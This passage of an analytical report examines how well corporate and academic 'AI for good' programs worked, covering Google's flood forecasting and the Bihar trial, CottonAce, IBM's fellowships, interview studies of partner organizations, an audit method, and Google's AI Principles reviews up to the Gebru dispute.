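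The trial had serious weaknesses. Wadhwani AI's local partners chose the farmers rather than assigning them at random, so the app users may have differed from the others in irrigation or sowing dates. The pandemic disrupted supervision, and the researchers replaced missing values with zeros, which could have hidden a real effect or created a false one. The trial therefore offers little support for the 20% figure, though it does not disprove it.

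The app's usage figures raise another doubt. Farmers were supposed to upload photographs at least once a week, but over the whole 2021 season the 6,284 users opened the app 11,379 times, less than twice each on average. Many could not have received much timely advice. The Next Web (2020) had reported more than 18,500 users a year earlier, perhaps because that count included neighbors who heard the advice secondhand.

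Even so, the technology spread. Google.org funded the project again, and Wadhwani AI worked with GIZ, Germany's development agency, to make CottonAce open source. India's government built the models into its National Pest Surveillance System, which covers 50 crops. When Google.org published its 2025 report, Wadhwani AI's technology was being extended to ten staple crops, including rice and wheat. The government system can bring the models to farmers without Google's grants, but the models' value to farmers will remain uncertain until someone measures it.

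WattTime, an American nonprofit, expanded its work through a larger coalition. Many power plants do not publish current emissions data, so WattTime proposed to estimate the figures from satellite images. A model uses the images to determine when a plant is running, and the team estimates the plant's annual emissions from the results. A Google engineer on a fellowship with the project helped work out how accurate the estimates were. In April 2021 Google described the project as part of Climate TRACE, a coalition that WattTime co-founded in 2019 to track nearly all human greenhouse gas emissions. Regulators could use such estimates to check what plant owners report, but in its account Google did not name one that had done so.

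### Google.org's later AI funding

Although Full Fact's funding ended, Google continued its AI philanthropy. In 2022 Google.org offered another $25 million for AI projects that advanced the United Nations' development goals. The money went to fifteen projects over three years, according to *Google awards $25M for AI projects to achieve global development goals* (Beasley, 2023). One recipient, the Kenyan nonprofit Jacaranda Health, received $1.4 million to improve a text message service for pregnant women and new mothers.

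A generative AI program followed in 2024. Over two rounds, it gave 41 nonprofits $50 million and technical support. Google.org put its total funding for the use of AI on social problems at more than $265 million, over ten times the value of the 2019 grants. It has committed $13 million to one of its newer projects, FireSat, a group of satellites intended to detect small wildfires within 20 minutes.

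A growing share of the money goes to teaching people to use AI. The $120 million AI Opportunity Fund pays for training that includes Google's own introductory course. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Two Decades In, Google.org Reimagines Its Role in the A.I. Era* reported another $17 million for training nonprofits, plus free guides to using Gemini to find grants and write social media posts. The guides can save a small charity a lot of work while introducing its staff to a Google product.

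Google.org reports that AI helps the organizations it funds reach their goals in about a third of the time and at half the cost, on average. It says that its report draws partly on what grantees told it, but does not state how many answered or how they calculated the savings. To calculate them, a charity has to estimate how long its work would have taken without AI, and a charity that hopes for another grant has a reason to overestimate.

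The goals also differ too much for the average to mean much. Google reported that Tabiya, a nonprofit that works on youth unemployment, had reached 8,000 jobseekers in half the time and at a quarter of the cost, but reaching jobseekers is different from finding them jobs. For Full Fact, the equivalent might be the hours it saves on monitoring broadcasts, which is useful but does not measure whether fewer people believe false claims.

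CottonAce shows the risk of relying on such reports. Its users described large gains in 2020, but these did not clearly appear a year later, when Wadhwani AI added a comparison group. More than 200 experts had already reviewed the 2019 applications to Google.org, so it could have made a similar comparison by following the projects that narrowly missed out and checking whether the winners achieved more.

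## Google's flood forecasts from a 2018 pilot to worldwide coverage

Google's own employees built its flood forecasting system, whereas outside organizations ran the projects in the AI Impact Challenge. The system sent its first alert in September 2018, in the Patna region of India. By 2026 it covered 150 countries, and a team at Google Research was still extending it, which makes it the clearest case of an AI for good project that continued. Unlike CottonAce, it has also been studied in a randomized trial, although the trial tested a way of delivering the warnings, not the forecasts themselves.

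### From river gauge to phone alert

Google announced in *Keeping people safe with AI-enabled flood forecasting* that India's Central Water Commission had agreed to supply river data for the pilot. *Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework* (Nevo, Morin and colleagues, 2021) describes the system when it covered most of India and Bangladesh. The system collected hourly water levels from river gauges, along with satellite estimates of rainfall. Software first corrected obvious errors, such as a misplaced decimal point.

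The hydrologic model then predicted how high the river would rise. It used two long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) in sequence. An LSTM is a neural network that processes a series of measurements one step at a time and keeps a running memory of them. The first processed about a week of past rainfall and water levels, and its memory became the starting point for the second, which predicted the level hour by hour for up to 48 hours. If the highest predicted level passed the gauge's warning mark, the system issued an alert.

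An inundation model, trained on radar images of past floods, predicted which land would flood. The simpler version divided the land into squares 16 meters across and compared the images with the river's level at the time to learn the level at which each square flooded. When the forecast passed that level, the map showed the square under water. A second version also estimated depth. It used a terrain map to find the height of the water at the flood's edges, extended a smooth surface between them, and subtracted the height of the ground. Google had earlier used a physics simulation of the moving water, but dropped it because it was less accurate and needed much more computing.

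The maps were useful but far from perfect. For at least half the areas, the models had four or fewer past floods to train on. Nevo and colleagues tested the models on years they had left out of the training data and measured the results with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted flooding that happened) and recall (the share of real flooding that the model predicted). The median score was about 69 out of 100. Nobody had measured the depth of the past floods, so the researchers could not check the depth estimates directly.

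Google sends the warnings through products people already use. In 2021 they appeared in Search and as icons in Maps, and Android phones in the threatened area received a notification in a local language. Government agencies and aid groups got emails and dashboards. Flood Hub, a free public website, shows the forecasts on a map.

### Rivers without gauges

This system depended on gauges, which most of the world's rivers lack. Poorer countries tend to publish the least river data, and conventional models need long records from each river. To address this, Google trained one model on many rivers at once.

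*Using AI to expand global access to reliable flood forecasts* (Matias and Nearing, 2024) explains how the model works. The model learned from daily flow records at 5,680 gauges, together with the weather and fixed characteristics of the land that drains into each river, such as its climate and land cover. From these, it learned how different kinds of land respond to rain and snow. To forecast a river without a gauge, it uses the characteristics of that river's land, a year of past weather and a seven-day weather forecast.

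*AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (2023), an early version of a study that *Nature* published in 2024, tested Google's model by predicting river flow at gauges withheld from training. It compared the results with those of GloFAS, a European public forecasting system. For floods of a size that occurs about once every two years, Google's model had the better F1 score at 70% of gauges. For ten-year floods, it scored better at only 49% and at least as well at 76%. GloFAS had an advantage because its developers had calibrated it on some of the test sites. On average, Google's five-day forecasts were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day forecasts. *AIFL* (2026), which introduces a global forecasting model developed outside Google, describes Google's model as a "strong data-driven benchmark" for rivers without gauges.

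Flash floods in cities posed a different problem because they can happen far from any river and almost no sensors record them. Google used its Gemini model to identify 2.6 million past floods from more than 5 million news reports, according to *Ask a Scientist* (Hunt, 2026), an interview with the head of the forecasting work. Google trained a model on these floods, and in March 2026 it added urban flash flood forecasts to Flood Hub, with up to 24 hours' notice.

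The flash flood forecasts are much coarser than the river maps. Zlydenko and Cohen (2026), in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*, reported that each forecast covers a square 20 kilometers across, so it can warn a city but can't identify the streets at risk. They estimated that official US flash flood warnings, judged on the same grid, caught 22% of major floods and that 44% of the warnings were correct. Google's model performed about as well in many of the countries that flood most often. The true share of correct warnings is probably higher for both, since some floods never make the news. Much of Africa had too few independent records to tell how well the model works there.

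### What the coverage figures count

The table shows how the river forecasts grew. The 2019 area comes from Google's *Tracking our progress on flood forecasting*, the 2020 figures from Fortune (2020), and the 2022 and 2023 figures from Google's *Helping more people stay safe with flood forecasting*. The 2024 figures come from Matias's *How we’re helping partners with improved and expanded AI-based flood forecasting* (2024), and the 2026 figures from Zlydenko and Cohen.

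| Date | Area covered | People living there | Longest warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | Patna region, India | Not stated | Not stated |
| 2019 | 11,600 square kilometers of India | Not stated | Not stated |
| September 2020 | India and large parts of Bangladesh | More than 200 million | 48 hours |
| 2022 | 20 countries | Not stated | 48 hours |
| 2023 | 80 countries | 460 million | 7 days |
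| November 2024 | 100 countries | 700 million | 7 days |
| March 2026 | 150 countries | More than 2 billion | 7 days |

The last increase may partly reflect a change in what Google counts. In 2024 the public map showed forecasts only where Google could check them against a real gauge. Matias reported that Google was also offering experts forecasts at 250,000 "virtual gauges", places without reliable sensors, in more than 150 countries. A Google Research project page gives the 150-country figure alongside the older figure of 700 million people. Zlydenko and Cohen wrote that the 2 billion figure applies to "the most significant" river floods, so many of those people may not get forecasts of smaller floods.

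The system also covered far more people than it alerted. In 2021 about 245 million people lived in the area it covered, and Google sent 115 million notifications to about 22 million of them, or roughly five each. Many of the others were in no danger that year, so the gap doesn't measure how many people missed a warning they needed. Measuring that required asking households.

### The Bihar trial

Bihar, the state that includes Patna, is the most flood-prone in India. In a 2019 survey of 81 flood-affected villages there, only about one in five respondents used a smartphone, according to *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials. Google knew about this problem early, and in 2019 it tried sending forecasts to village leaders through SEEDS, an Indian nonprofit.

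In *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool*, Jagnani and Pande (2019) registered a trial of a more organized solution. The two economists, now at Tufts and Yale, worked with Google and Yuganter, a local nonprofit. Their sample was 319 panchayats, village councils that typically cover two to five villages each, in twelve districts. Together, these councils govern more than 3.6 million people. The economists randomly assigned 160 councils to receive volunteers and used the other 159 as the control group. When Google issued an alert, the volunteers spread it by loudspeaker, phone calls, text messages and home visits. Android users in both groups got the alerts directly from Google.

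The researchers planned to measure who heard the warnings, what households did before and after a flood, and how their health, income and death rates changed. The fullest results are in IDinsight's *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar* (2025), by the research organization that surveyed 5,582 households after the 2023 flood season. IDinsight called the results early. They compare households in areas with volunteers to those in areas without:

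| Outcome | 2022 season | 2023 season |
|---|---|---|
| Additional alerts per household | 2.40 (up 294%) | 3.52 (up 503%) |
| More likely to receive any alert | 26% | 71% |
| More likely to receive one before the water arrived | 45% | 83% |
| More likely to trust the alerts completely | 56% | 91% |

Based on these percentages, the average household without volunteers would have received less than one alert per season, compared with three or four for a household with them. Google's forecasts were the same for both groups. A warning system that relies on smartphones therefore failed to deliver most of the alerts that households without volunteers could have received, even in a region where Google had worked for years.

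The volunteers also appear to have improved health. Households in their areas spent about 6,890 rupees (36%) less on treating illness and 1,730 rupees (9%) less on treating injuries. Both percentages work out to the same starting amount of about 19,400 rupees, so they are probably shares of total medical spending. If so, the combined saving was about 44%.

Among the worst-flooded households, those with volunteers scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on an index of economic well-being. That would move a household from the middle of the range to about the 56th percentile. These households were less likely to spend their savings, mortgage property, take out loans or cut back on essentials. The gain is modest, but flood warnings can't save crops that are already planted.

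Estimates of the program's value vary widely. IDinsight reported that each dollar spent would save households $12 to $36 in medical costs in a severe flood season. In IFMR and Krea University's *Building AI for Public Good* (2026), the researchers' own center put the health benefits at $12 to $273 per dollar. Even the lower figure would make the program well worth its cost, but the upper one must depend heavily on assumptions about the severity of floods or the value of better health. Jagnani lists the full study on his website without naming a journal. The surveyors reached only about 79% of their sample, and families who had moved away after a flood may have been the hardest to find.

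Every council had access to Google's forecasts, so the trial measures what volunteers add to them. It can't show how much people benefited compared with having no Google forecast, or with having volunteers pass on the government's warnings instead. The volunteers also did other outreach during floods, which may account for some of the benefit. Neither IDinsight nor the researchers' center estimated how many deaths the warnings prevented.

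GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, planned a trial in Bangladesh for 2026 that could fill part of this gap. The news site Rest of World reported that some families would receive about $85 before a flood and others the same sum afterward. A third group would get only a warning, and a fourth nothing. Comparing the last two groups would show how much a warning alone helps. Idris Mollah, a farmer in the trial area, told the site that with only a forecast he would talk to his neighbors and "do what I can," while cash would let him store food and strengthen his house.

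Deborah Cohen, who leads Google's forecasting work, told Hunt that incomes more than doubled and food insecurity fell by 90% in an earlier GiveDirectly project in Nigeria. Cohen mentioned no comparison group, and the recipients got cash as well as the benefit of a forecast, so those figures are weak evidence of how much the forecast itself helped.

### Why Google kept the team

The work suited a research laboratory because predicting floods on rivers without gauges was an open scientific problem, and solving it led to a paper in *Nature* and collaborations with universities. Scientists could advance their careers at Google by improving the forecasts, which is harder to do by maintaining a finished charity project. Once the river model worked, flash floods were a new problem to study.

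The project also had a senior supporter in Yossi Matias, a co-author of the 2021 paper who was head of Google Research by 2024. The 2021 paper had 30 authors from Google, but only four of them were among the 21 colleagues whom Zlydenko and Cohen thanked in 2026. Neither list covers the whole staff, but the small overlap suggests that the project survived because Google kept assigning people to it, not because the original team stayed.

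Google could reach people at lower cost because it already had Search, Maps and Android. Flood warnings also make each of these products more useful. The flash flood model takes some of its weather forecasts from Google DeepMind, and Google used Gemini to build the model's training data. The team could therefore benefit from work that Google was paying for anyway.

Flood forecasts also threaten very little of Google's revenue, and they don't require another department to delay a product or turn away a customer. They are politically safer than Full Fact's work, which involves criticizing politicians, because governments want the information. The main risk is a bad forecast, and Google recognized in 2019 that it could lose the public's trust by issuing false alarms.

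Google has since released its hydrologic modeling software as open source, so national weather services can use it with their own data to produce forecasts. If Google closed the project, those agencies could keep forecasting, but they would need another way to send warnings to people's phones.

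## What partner organizations received

Most AI for good projects lack a permanent in-house team like the one that runs Google's flood forecasts. A company or university builds something for a charity or public body, its engineers move on, and the partner has to run whatever they leave behind. For many partners, the support ended before there was anything to run.

### IBM's Science for Social Good

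IBM's program grew out of volunteer projects that Kush Varshney, a machine learning researcher at the company, had done for DataKind, which matches data scientists with nonprofits. One project helped GiveDirectly find the poorest villages in western Kenya by comparing the numbers of thatched and metal roofs in satellite images. Varshney told ACM ByteCast (2023), a computing podcast, that he and Saška Mojsilović, who led his group, then decided to try something similar inside IBM.

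In January 2016 IBM Research (2016) announced a 12-week summer fellowship for graduate students and a one-year fellowship for a postdoctoral researcher. IBM scientists would mentor the fellows. IBM and the partner organization would obtain the data, set the objectives and agree on the outcomes before a student arrived, because the student could otherwise easily spend the whole summer looking for data.

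The public launch followed in June 2017, with 12 projects planned for that year, according to Philanthropy New York's *IBM Turns to Artificial Intelligence to Solve Poverty, Hunger, and Illiteracy* (2017). One partner, the CityLink Center in Cincinnati, wanted to know which combinations of classes and counseling helped its clients out of poverty. By 2019 the program had hosted 36 fellows. IBM does not appear to have published a total number of projects.

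IBM does not appear to have announced an end to the program. Varshney's CV (2026) lists four awards from 2022 for projects with nonprofits, including the Urban Institute and a diaper bank in Washington. IBM still described the program in the present tense in 2024. Neither source shows that IBM still takes fellows, so the program's status in 2026 is unclear.

Similar programs are easier to trace. Google's *AI for social good awards* paired academics with nonprofits, and Google now lists them among its past programs. The university-based Data Science for Social Good fellowship began in 2013, paused during the pandemic and moved to Carnegie Mellon University. *What Makes a Good DSSG Project?* (Data Science for Social Good, February 2026) explains how the fellowship's organizers choose partners.

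### The case for shared platforms

By 2019 the founders of IBM's program had doubts about it and about how the rest of the field worked. Varshney and Mojsilović (2019), in *Open Platforms for Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, wrote that arguably no project in the movement had achieved "a truly measurable and lasting impact". They blamed custom-built projects, which took a lot of time from both sides and produced little work that carried over to the next one. The charity then had to install, monitor and maintain the result, often without the staff to do it.

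Varshney and Mojsilović proposed shared platforms instead. A technology company would build the common parts once and keep a team improving them, and each charity would adapt them to its own data. Foundations would bring the charities together and show the company that there was demand. The two had repeatedly seen the same needs. ACAPS, which analyzes humanitarian crises, wanted software to sort news and agency reports. The United Nations Development Programme wanted to match sentences in national plans to the UN's development goals. Both tasks require software that can analyze the meaning of a text.

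A shared platform would spread the cost of maintenance over many users, but it could also spread mistakes. When Varshney and his colleagues rechecked the roof-counting model in Kenya, they found it was biased because it counted buildings in a family's compound other than the main house. On a shared platform, that error could have reached other charities, although one team could also have fixed it for all of them.

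### Two of fourteen projects

For *Come to us first* (2024), Lin, Karusala and colleagues asked partner organizations what they had received from AI for good projects. They emailed 50 organizations that had taken part, and 14 replied. Through these replies and further introductions, they interviewed 16 people for about an hour each between August and October 2023. The interviewees worked for nonprofits, international bodies and government agencies, in fields such as farming, public health and refugee aid. They described 14 projects, only two of which had reached real-world use.

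Seven of the interviewees had started a project on their organization's behalf, often because it needed software it couldn't build. Outside technologists had approached five others, and employers had assigned the remaining four to a project. The table shows how six of the projects began and ended.

| Project | How it began | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing policy documents | The organization applied for a technology company's grant | A published paper; support stopped after three months |
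| Ranking environmental complaints in Chile | A government agency applied to a summer program | No working system after three months |
| Estimating the quality of grassland | The organization hired outside developers | Funding and technical support stopped after a year |
| Language model for an Indigenous language | Outside researchers approached the organization | Publications, but the community did not adopt the model |
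| Chatbot for farmers | The organization started the project with a university | In use; the organization's own staff run it |
| Detecting election misinformation | The organization hired a software company | In use by government agencies |

Support most often stopped because funding was short. In the policy documents project, the organization sent the company several ideas, and the company picked one that was not the organization's priority. The grant then provided three months of help from a student research team, which was enough time to build a model and write a paper. The organization's managers, however, had expected a tool that would turn an uploaded document into a spreadsheet at the press of a button.

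University researchers also had little reason to stay after publishing. One interviewee said that research labs "finish the paper, and that's it". A data science manager who worked on refugee issues described a different conflict of interest with companies, which wanted to sell their software, while the manager's organization wanted to adapt it. Legal problems sometimes stopped organizations from buying products they wanted.

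The partners also lost time to these failures. For the grassland project, the organization's staff had to take about a thousand measurements of grass in the field. Other partners spent time cleaning data, obtaining ethical approval, or persuading local people to trust the project.

The two organizations that got working systems had both started their projects themselves, helped choose the solution, and made sure their staff learned to use it. The farmers' chatbot outlasted the university's involvement because the organization had insisted on training. The election tool used linear regression, a simple statistical method, so it didn't need highly trained analysts.

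Lin and colleagues concluded that partner organizations should help lead projects from the start. This is plausible, but two successes can't establish it. Five other interviewees had also started their own projects, and none of those reached deployment. The success rate of two in fourteen is also uncertain. Some projects were still under way and may have produced working systems later, but the researchers found the organizations through public websites and reports, which probably favors projects that went well.

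### What stops researchers from finishing

Researchers report more success with the same kind of work. Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 researchers between March and August 2025 for *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*. They list 38 projects, including five of their own, and mark 23 (61%) as deployed, compared with 14% in the interviews with partners.

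The gap has at least two likely causes. Majumdar and colleagues recruited authors of published papers and asked first about those papers, so projects that had produced nothing were less likely to come up. They also counted some projects as deployed even though the partner did not run them. In one, software chose which homeless young people should act as peer leaders in an HIV prevention program, which a team of social work researchers delivered at drop-in centers with its own staff and funding. Majumdar and colleagues also cite a McKinsey report in which 72% of projects never left research and development, which is much closer to the partners' experience.

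Many of the obstacles came from how academic careers work. One interviewee said that a doctoral student might spend months on engineering with no clear prospect of a paper, while peers published three a year. Some projects stopped when students graduated because nobody took over.

Other obstacles came from the partners. A senior wildlife official liked the idea of using AI to plan patrols, but the rangers said they needed better shoes and guns. One research team spent months on a project before learning that its partner had never collected the necessary data. Volunteers left after the researchers trained them. A system built for one set of rules became less useful when the rules changed.

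One researcher's group gave conservation organizations grants to hire people to maintain its software, but the organizations still couldn't maintain it. The researcher said that a sophisticated system could require millions of dollars' worth of software engineering, which a university can't provide, and that a company partner had made some large deployments possible.

This is the best argument for company programs, but companies can lose interest in a project. After ChatGPT launched, one researcher's industry partner turned to generative AI and gave their joint project a lower priority.

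The interviewees disagreed about whether reusable tools would help. Some wanted to build on large general-purpose AI models, which would save labor in much the same way as the platforms IBM's founders had proposed. Others thought only a custom model could capture the details of a local problem and earn the partner's trust.

### What Microsoft's lab admitted, and what nobody has counted

Microsoft's AI for Good team found deployment difficult even though it had the company's engineers. In *Becoming Good at AI for Good*, the team wrote that there were "many more press releases, blog posts, and promising published results" than working systems doing good. It considered adoption, which depends on the partner's staff choosing to use the tool, even harder than deployment.

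The team also said it struggled to measure its impact because a charity's goals may be several steps removed from what a model produces, and because the engineers often never saw what happened in the field. It recommended tracking more direct effects, such as the hours a tool saved, alongside the partner's own measures of success.

None of this research gives a success rate for a company's program. Of the 16 people Lin and colleagues interviewed, five had an industry partner, and four of those five also had a university partner. The study does not name the companies. Majumdar and colleagues warn that their findings apply mainly to academic groups in richer countries. The Microsoft paper covers a company program, but Microsoft staff wrote most of it and did not count how many of their projects were put to use.

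The academic results may therefore be too pessimistic for some company programs. According to a figure cited by Majumdar and colleagues, 55% of projects had less than $250,000 in funding, whereas the average grant to Google's 2019 winners was five times that amount. Full Fact also had its own engineers and several years of support. A 12-week IBM fellowship or a small grant of Microsoft computing looks more like the projects that failed. Testing this would require a company to publish a full list of its recipients and let outside researchers contact them a few years later. The researchers could then include organizations that had stopped using their tools and that rarely appear in a donor's success stories.

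### Help without a working system

A project can also be useful without leaving behind any software. Microsoft's team described jobs in which it runs a model once and gives the partner the results for further analysis, so the partner has no system to maintain. Other research can inform policy. Majumdar and colleagues list two projects as having supported advocacy, one on forecasting evictions and the other on services for homeless people.

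A project can also change how an organization understands its problem. The Chilean official who had wanted a working system said the summer project at least gave the agency "a better understanding of this big problem". Several researchers said they start with a quick analysis of the partner's data to answer an urgent question and build trust. For a small charity, that answer may be more useful than the model that comes later.

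These benefits are easiest to believe when the partner can name something its staff now do differently. Microsoft's team, for instance, automated the sorting of reports on the Syrian war for the Carter Center, a US nonprofit, so that analysts could spend more time interpreting them. Lin and colleagues' interviewees named some much weaker benefits. One valued the publicity, which could help with the next grant application, and another mentioned the "wow effect" on the organization's leaders. Neither benefit does much for the people these organizations serve, such as farmers or refugees. The interviewees had lowered their expectations as their projects went on.

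Deployment does not prove a benefit either. Shi and colleagues pointed out that AI research can have a social impact without doing good. India's government adopted CottonAce's models without clear evidence that they helped farmers.

### An audit for claims of social benefit

*Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) proposes a standard way to examine such claims, called the Impact-AI method. The three researchers work at a German institute for internet research and developed the method with Greenpeace and Economy for the Common Good, an organization that assesses what companies contribute to the public interest.

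The auditors first collect public information and ask the project's owners for funding details, reports and technical documents. They also talk to independent experts in the field. They then adapt their questions to the project, because a tool for mediating political conflicts, for example, could cause different harms from one that tracks wildlife.

Four interviews follow, covering 68 topics and 218 questions. Two are with an organizational leader of the project and two with a technical leader:

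- **Project governance:** what the project is supposed to change, how it will do so, and why it needs AI.
- **Project sustainability:** who can use the system, whether the people it affects helped design it, who pays for it, and how it will continue.
- **System facts:** how the model works, where its data came from, and how well it performs.
- **System sustainability:** privacy, discrimination, energy use, and whether others can reuse the model and data.

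The auditors may also interview users or people the system affects. They then analyze the transcripts and documents, and rate the project on 32 criteria using a five-step color scale from green to red. The ratings are meant to show the owners what to improve and to give the public a readable summary.

The questions about funding and continuation address the problems that ended many of the projects in the interview studies. An auditor who asked them early could warn a charity if nobody had planned for maintenance. Asking why a project needs AI could also show that a simpler method would do.

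However, the audit method relies heavily on what project leaders say about their own work. Interviews with users are optional, and project owners have to agree to an audit, so those with the most to hide can refuse. Züger and colleagues had completed two audits when they wrote the paper and planned to apply the method to 15 projects. They also hoped to add experiments on the models and data.

Even a thorough audit of this kind can't show whether people would have been just as well off without the project. That requires a comparison group, as in the Bihar flood trial. But an audit is cheaper and covers more subjects, including energy use and privacy, so a funder could use audits to screen many projects and reserve trials for the few that reach large numbers of people.

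## Google's AI Principles and the teams that applied them

Google's AI Principles left more evidence than most ethics programs because the company reported every year on how it applied them, though products it decided not to build have no users to interview. In January 2024, Google broke up the team that reviewed projects against the principles, and in February 2025 it dropped the list of technologies it had promised not to build.

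### The promise of June 2018

Google later wrote that it had begun drafting an ethical charter in 2017, before Project Maven became public, but it published the result only after the staff protest over that contract. Google set out seven aims. AI should:

- be socially beneficial, with likely benefits well above the foreseeable risks
- avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias
- be built and tested for safety
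- be accountable to people, with chances to give feedback, get an explanation and appeal
- protect privacy, with notice, consent and control over data
- uphold high scientific standards
- be available for uses that fit these principles

Google also named four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks
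- weapons, and other technology whose main purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms
- technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Google called its principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Only the clause on weapons came close to a flat ban. The clause on overall harm repeated the first aim's weighing of benefits and risks. The clause on surveillance depended on norms that Google's reviewers were still trying to define four years later. In 2022 they worked with Business for Social Responsibility, an outside group, and concluded that acceptable surveillance must at least be legitimate, legal, necessary and proportionate.

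Even the weapons clause covered only technology whose main purpose was to injure people, such as a missile guidance system. It missed language models and programs that label objects in photographs, which an army can also use to choose targets. Google dealt with such products under the seventh aim. Reviewers had to consider how easily someone could adapt a technology to a harmful use and whether Google was selling a general tool or building something to order.

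### How a project went through review

Jen Gennai, who had run user research for Google's trust and safety staff and helped write the principles, founded the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to apply them. It started with half a dozen full-time employees and had grown to about 30 by the end of 2023. They included ethicists, human rights specialists and user researchers. A one-page summary, Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, divides their work into four steps:

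1. Any team could ask for advice, and reviewers also looked through new research papers and product ideas. They decided which principles applied.
2. The reviewers estimated how large the benefits and harms could be. They consulted colleagues who knew about privacy, security or fairness, and looked for precedents in earlier reviews, much as a judge would.
3. They decided whether Google should pursue the project. If the decision could affect several products, a council of senior executives made it.
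4. They recommended tests, such as a check for bias, and ways to reduce the harm. The project's team then made changes.

By 2022 the reviewers were using a more formal method, which Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes. They first imagined the product without any safeguards and multiplied the size of a possible harm by its likelihood and frequency. They also counted the harm of not launching. For example, a tool that helps doctors diagnose a disease might raise privacy concerns, but withholding it could leave patients worse off.

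Some parts of the company had their own reviewers. Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI to other organizations, had two committees, nicknamed Iced Tea and Lemonaid, one for its products and the other for custom deals. The Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of more than a dozen top executives and engineers, ranked above all these reviewers and handled the hardest cases.

The number of reviews grew quickly. Google reported more than 100 in the first six months. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) put the 2023 total at more than 500, over twice as many as the year before, most of them for products that used generative AI. If the central team of 30 had done all of that year's reviews alone, each member would have completed about one every three weeks.

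The review system had two weaknesses from the start. First, it partly depended on teams coming forward, and Google wrote only that it "encouraged" employees to apply for a review. By 2023 Google said it reviewed every generative AI project, which fixed much of this problem. Second, only Google employees had the power to decide. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that truly transparent and independent company committees would be welcome but were not realistic.

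### What the reviewers changed or stopped

Most projects passed. Google wrote in 2022 that it approved the majority for launch once the teams had followed the reviewers' suggestions. It does not appear to have published a count of refusals, but the company and its executives have described several cases:

| Project | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose face recognition service | Held back in 2018 | Google later sold a restricted service that recognizes celebrities |
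| Research on lip-reading software | Modified in 2018 | Researchers spelled out the benefits for disabled people and the model's limits |
| New services that read emotions | Held back in 2020 | In 2021 Google also put an older service, which sorted faces by expression, under review |
| Custom credit scoring | Refused in 2020 | Google Cloud paused all custom work of this kind |
| Detecting stress in callers' voices | Declined by January 2022 | No later launch known |
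| Imagen, an image generator | Withheld from the public in 2022 | Google decided in 2023 to offer image generation with filters |

The best-documented case began in September 2020, when a financial company asked Google Cloud to help it decide whom to lend to. According to Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted to enter it. The Lemonaid committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the deal in October, reasoning that a system trained on past lending would learn past discrimination. The committee then stopped all financial deals concerning creditworthiness until someone solved the problem.

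By refusing, Google gave up a paying customer in a business it wanted to enter. The refusal was meant to be temporary, and the committee told the sales staff that Google Cloud still aimed to build credit products once research on bias had advanced enough. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) confirmed that the pause was still in force and that a product committee had reached the same conclusion in 2019.

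In another custom deal, a customer wanted call center software that judged how stressed callers were from their breathing and tone of voice. Fortune (2022) reported that Google avoided the project. Andrew Moore, who ran AI at Google Cloud, said the company was also wary of software to check that factory workers were wearing safety equipment, because managers could use it to obstruct a union and a repressive government could use it to track dissidents.

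Google gradually relaxed its restrictions on Imagen, its image-generation model. Reviewers worried about fake photographs of real people, so Google at first blocked the model from drawing people, even in internal tests. Employees complained, particularly because competitors' models could do it. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and found that existing software could pick out the photorealistic ones, so Google allowed pictures of people as long as no face looked real. It still kept Imagen from the public in 2022, partly because the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to gender stereotypes. A year later Google agreed to offer image generation, including realistic people, with tests and filters. The filters may have improved enough to justify this, but Google's competitors had also shown that it would lose users by waiting.

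Google handled language models similarly. In 2021 the executive council allowed research on them to continue "cautiously" but ruled that Google should launch none without a full review. LaMDA, an early conversational model, went through eleven reviews, and Google gave outsiders limited access to it through an experimental app. In 2023 the review team assessed Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, and the company launched it to the public. The reviews changed the filters and launch timing of Google's most valuable AI products but are not known to have permanently kept any off the market.

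### The dispute over the language model paper

The Ethical AI team, which had about a dozen members, published research on the harms of AI but had no formal power over products. Timnit Gebru, a co-author of *Gender Shades*, led it with Margaret Mitchell.

In 2020 Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on large language models. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarized its four main concerns. Training the models used a lot of energy. They learned racist and sexist language from more text than anyone could check. The money spent on them could have gone to other kinds of AI. People could use them to deceive others because they wrote so fluently. Google had already built one such model, BERT, into its search engine.

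A week before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a vice president of engineering, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru objected and set conditions for staying. On December 2 she announced that Google had forced her out.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email to employees. Platformer published it, along with one of Gebru's emails, in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that Gebru and her co-authors had given reviewers one day's notice instead of the required two weeks and had submitted the paper without waiting for an answer. He said the paper left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru demanded to know everyone who had been consulted and said she would otherwise leave Google on a date to be agreed. Google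 accepted what it called her resignation.

Gebru said Google fired her. She had offered to discuss a last day after her vacation, but the company cut off her email account before she returned. Before she left, she wrote in a message to a group of colleagues that the press and policy staff had known about the paper before she wrote it. More than 30 researchers had received it for comment. Her managers would not tell her who had objected, and at first a manager could only read the criticisms to her from a confidential document. Google also objected to her message, in which she told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference.

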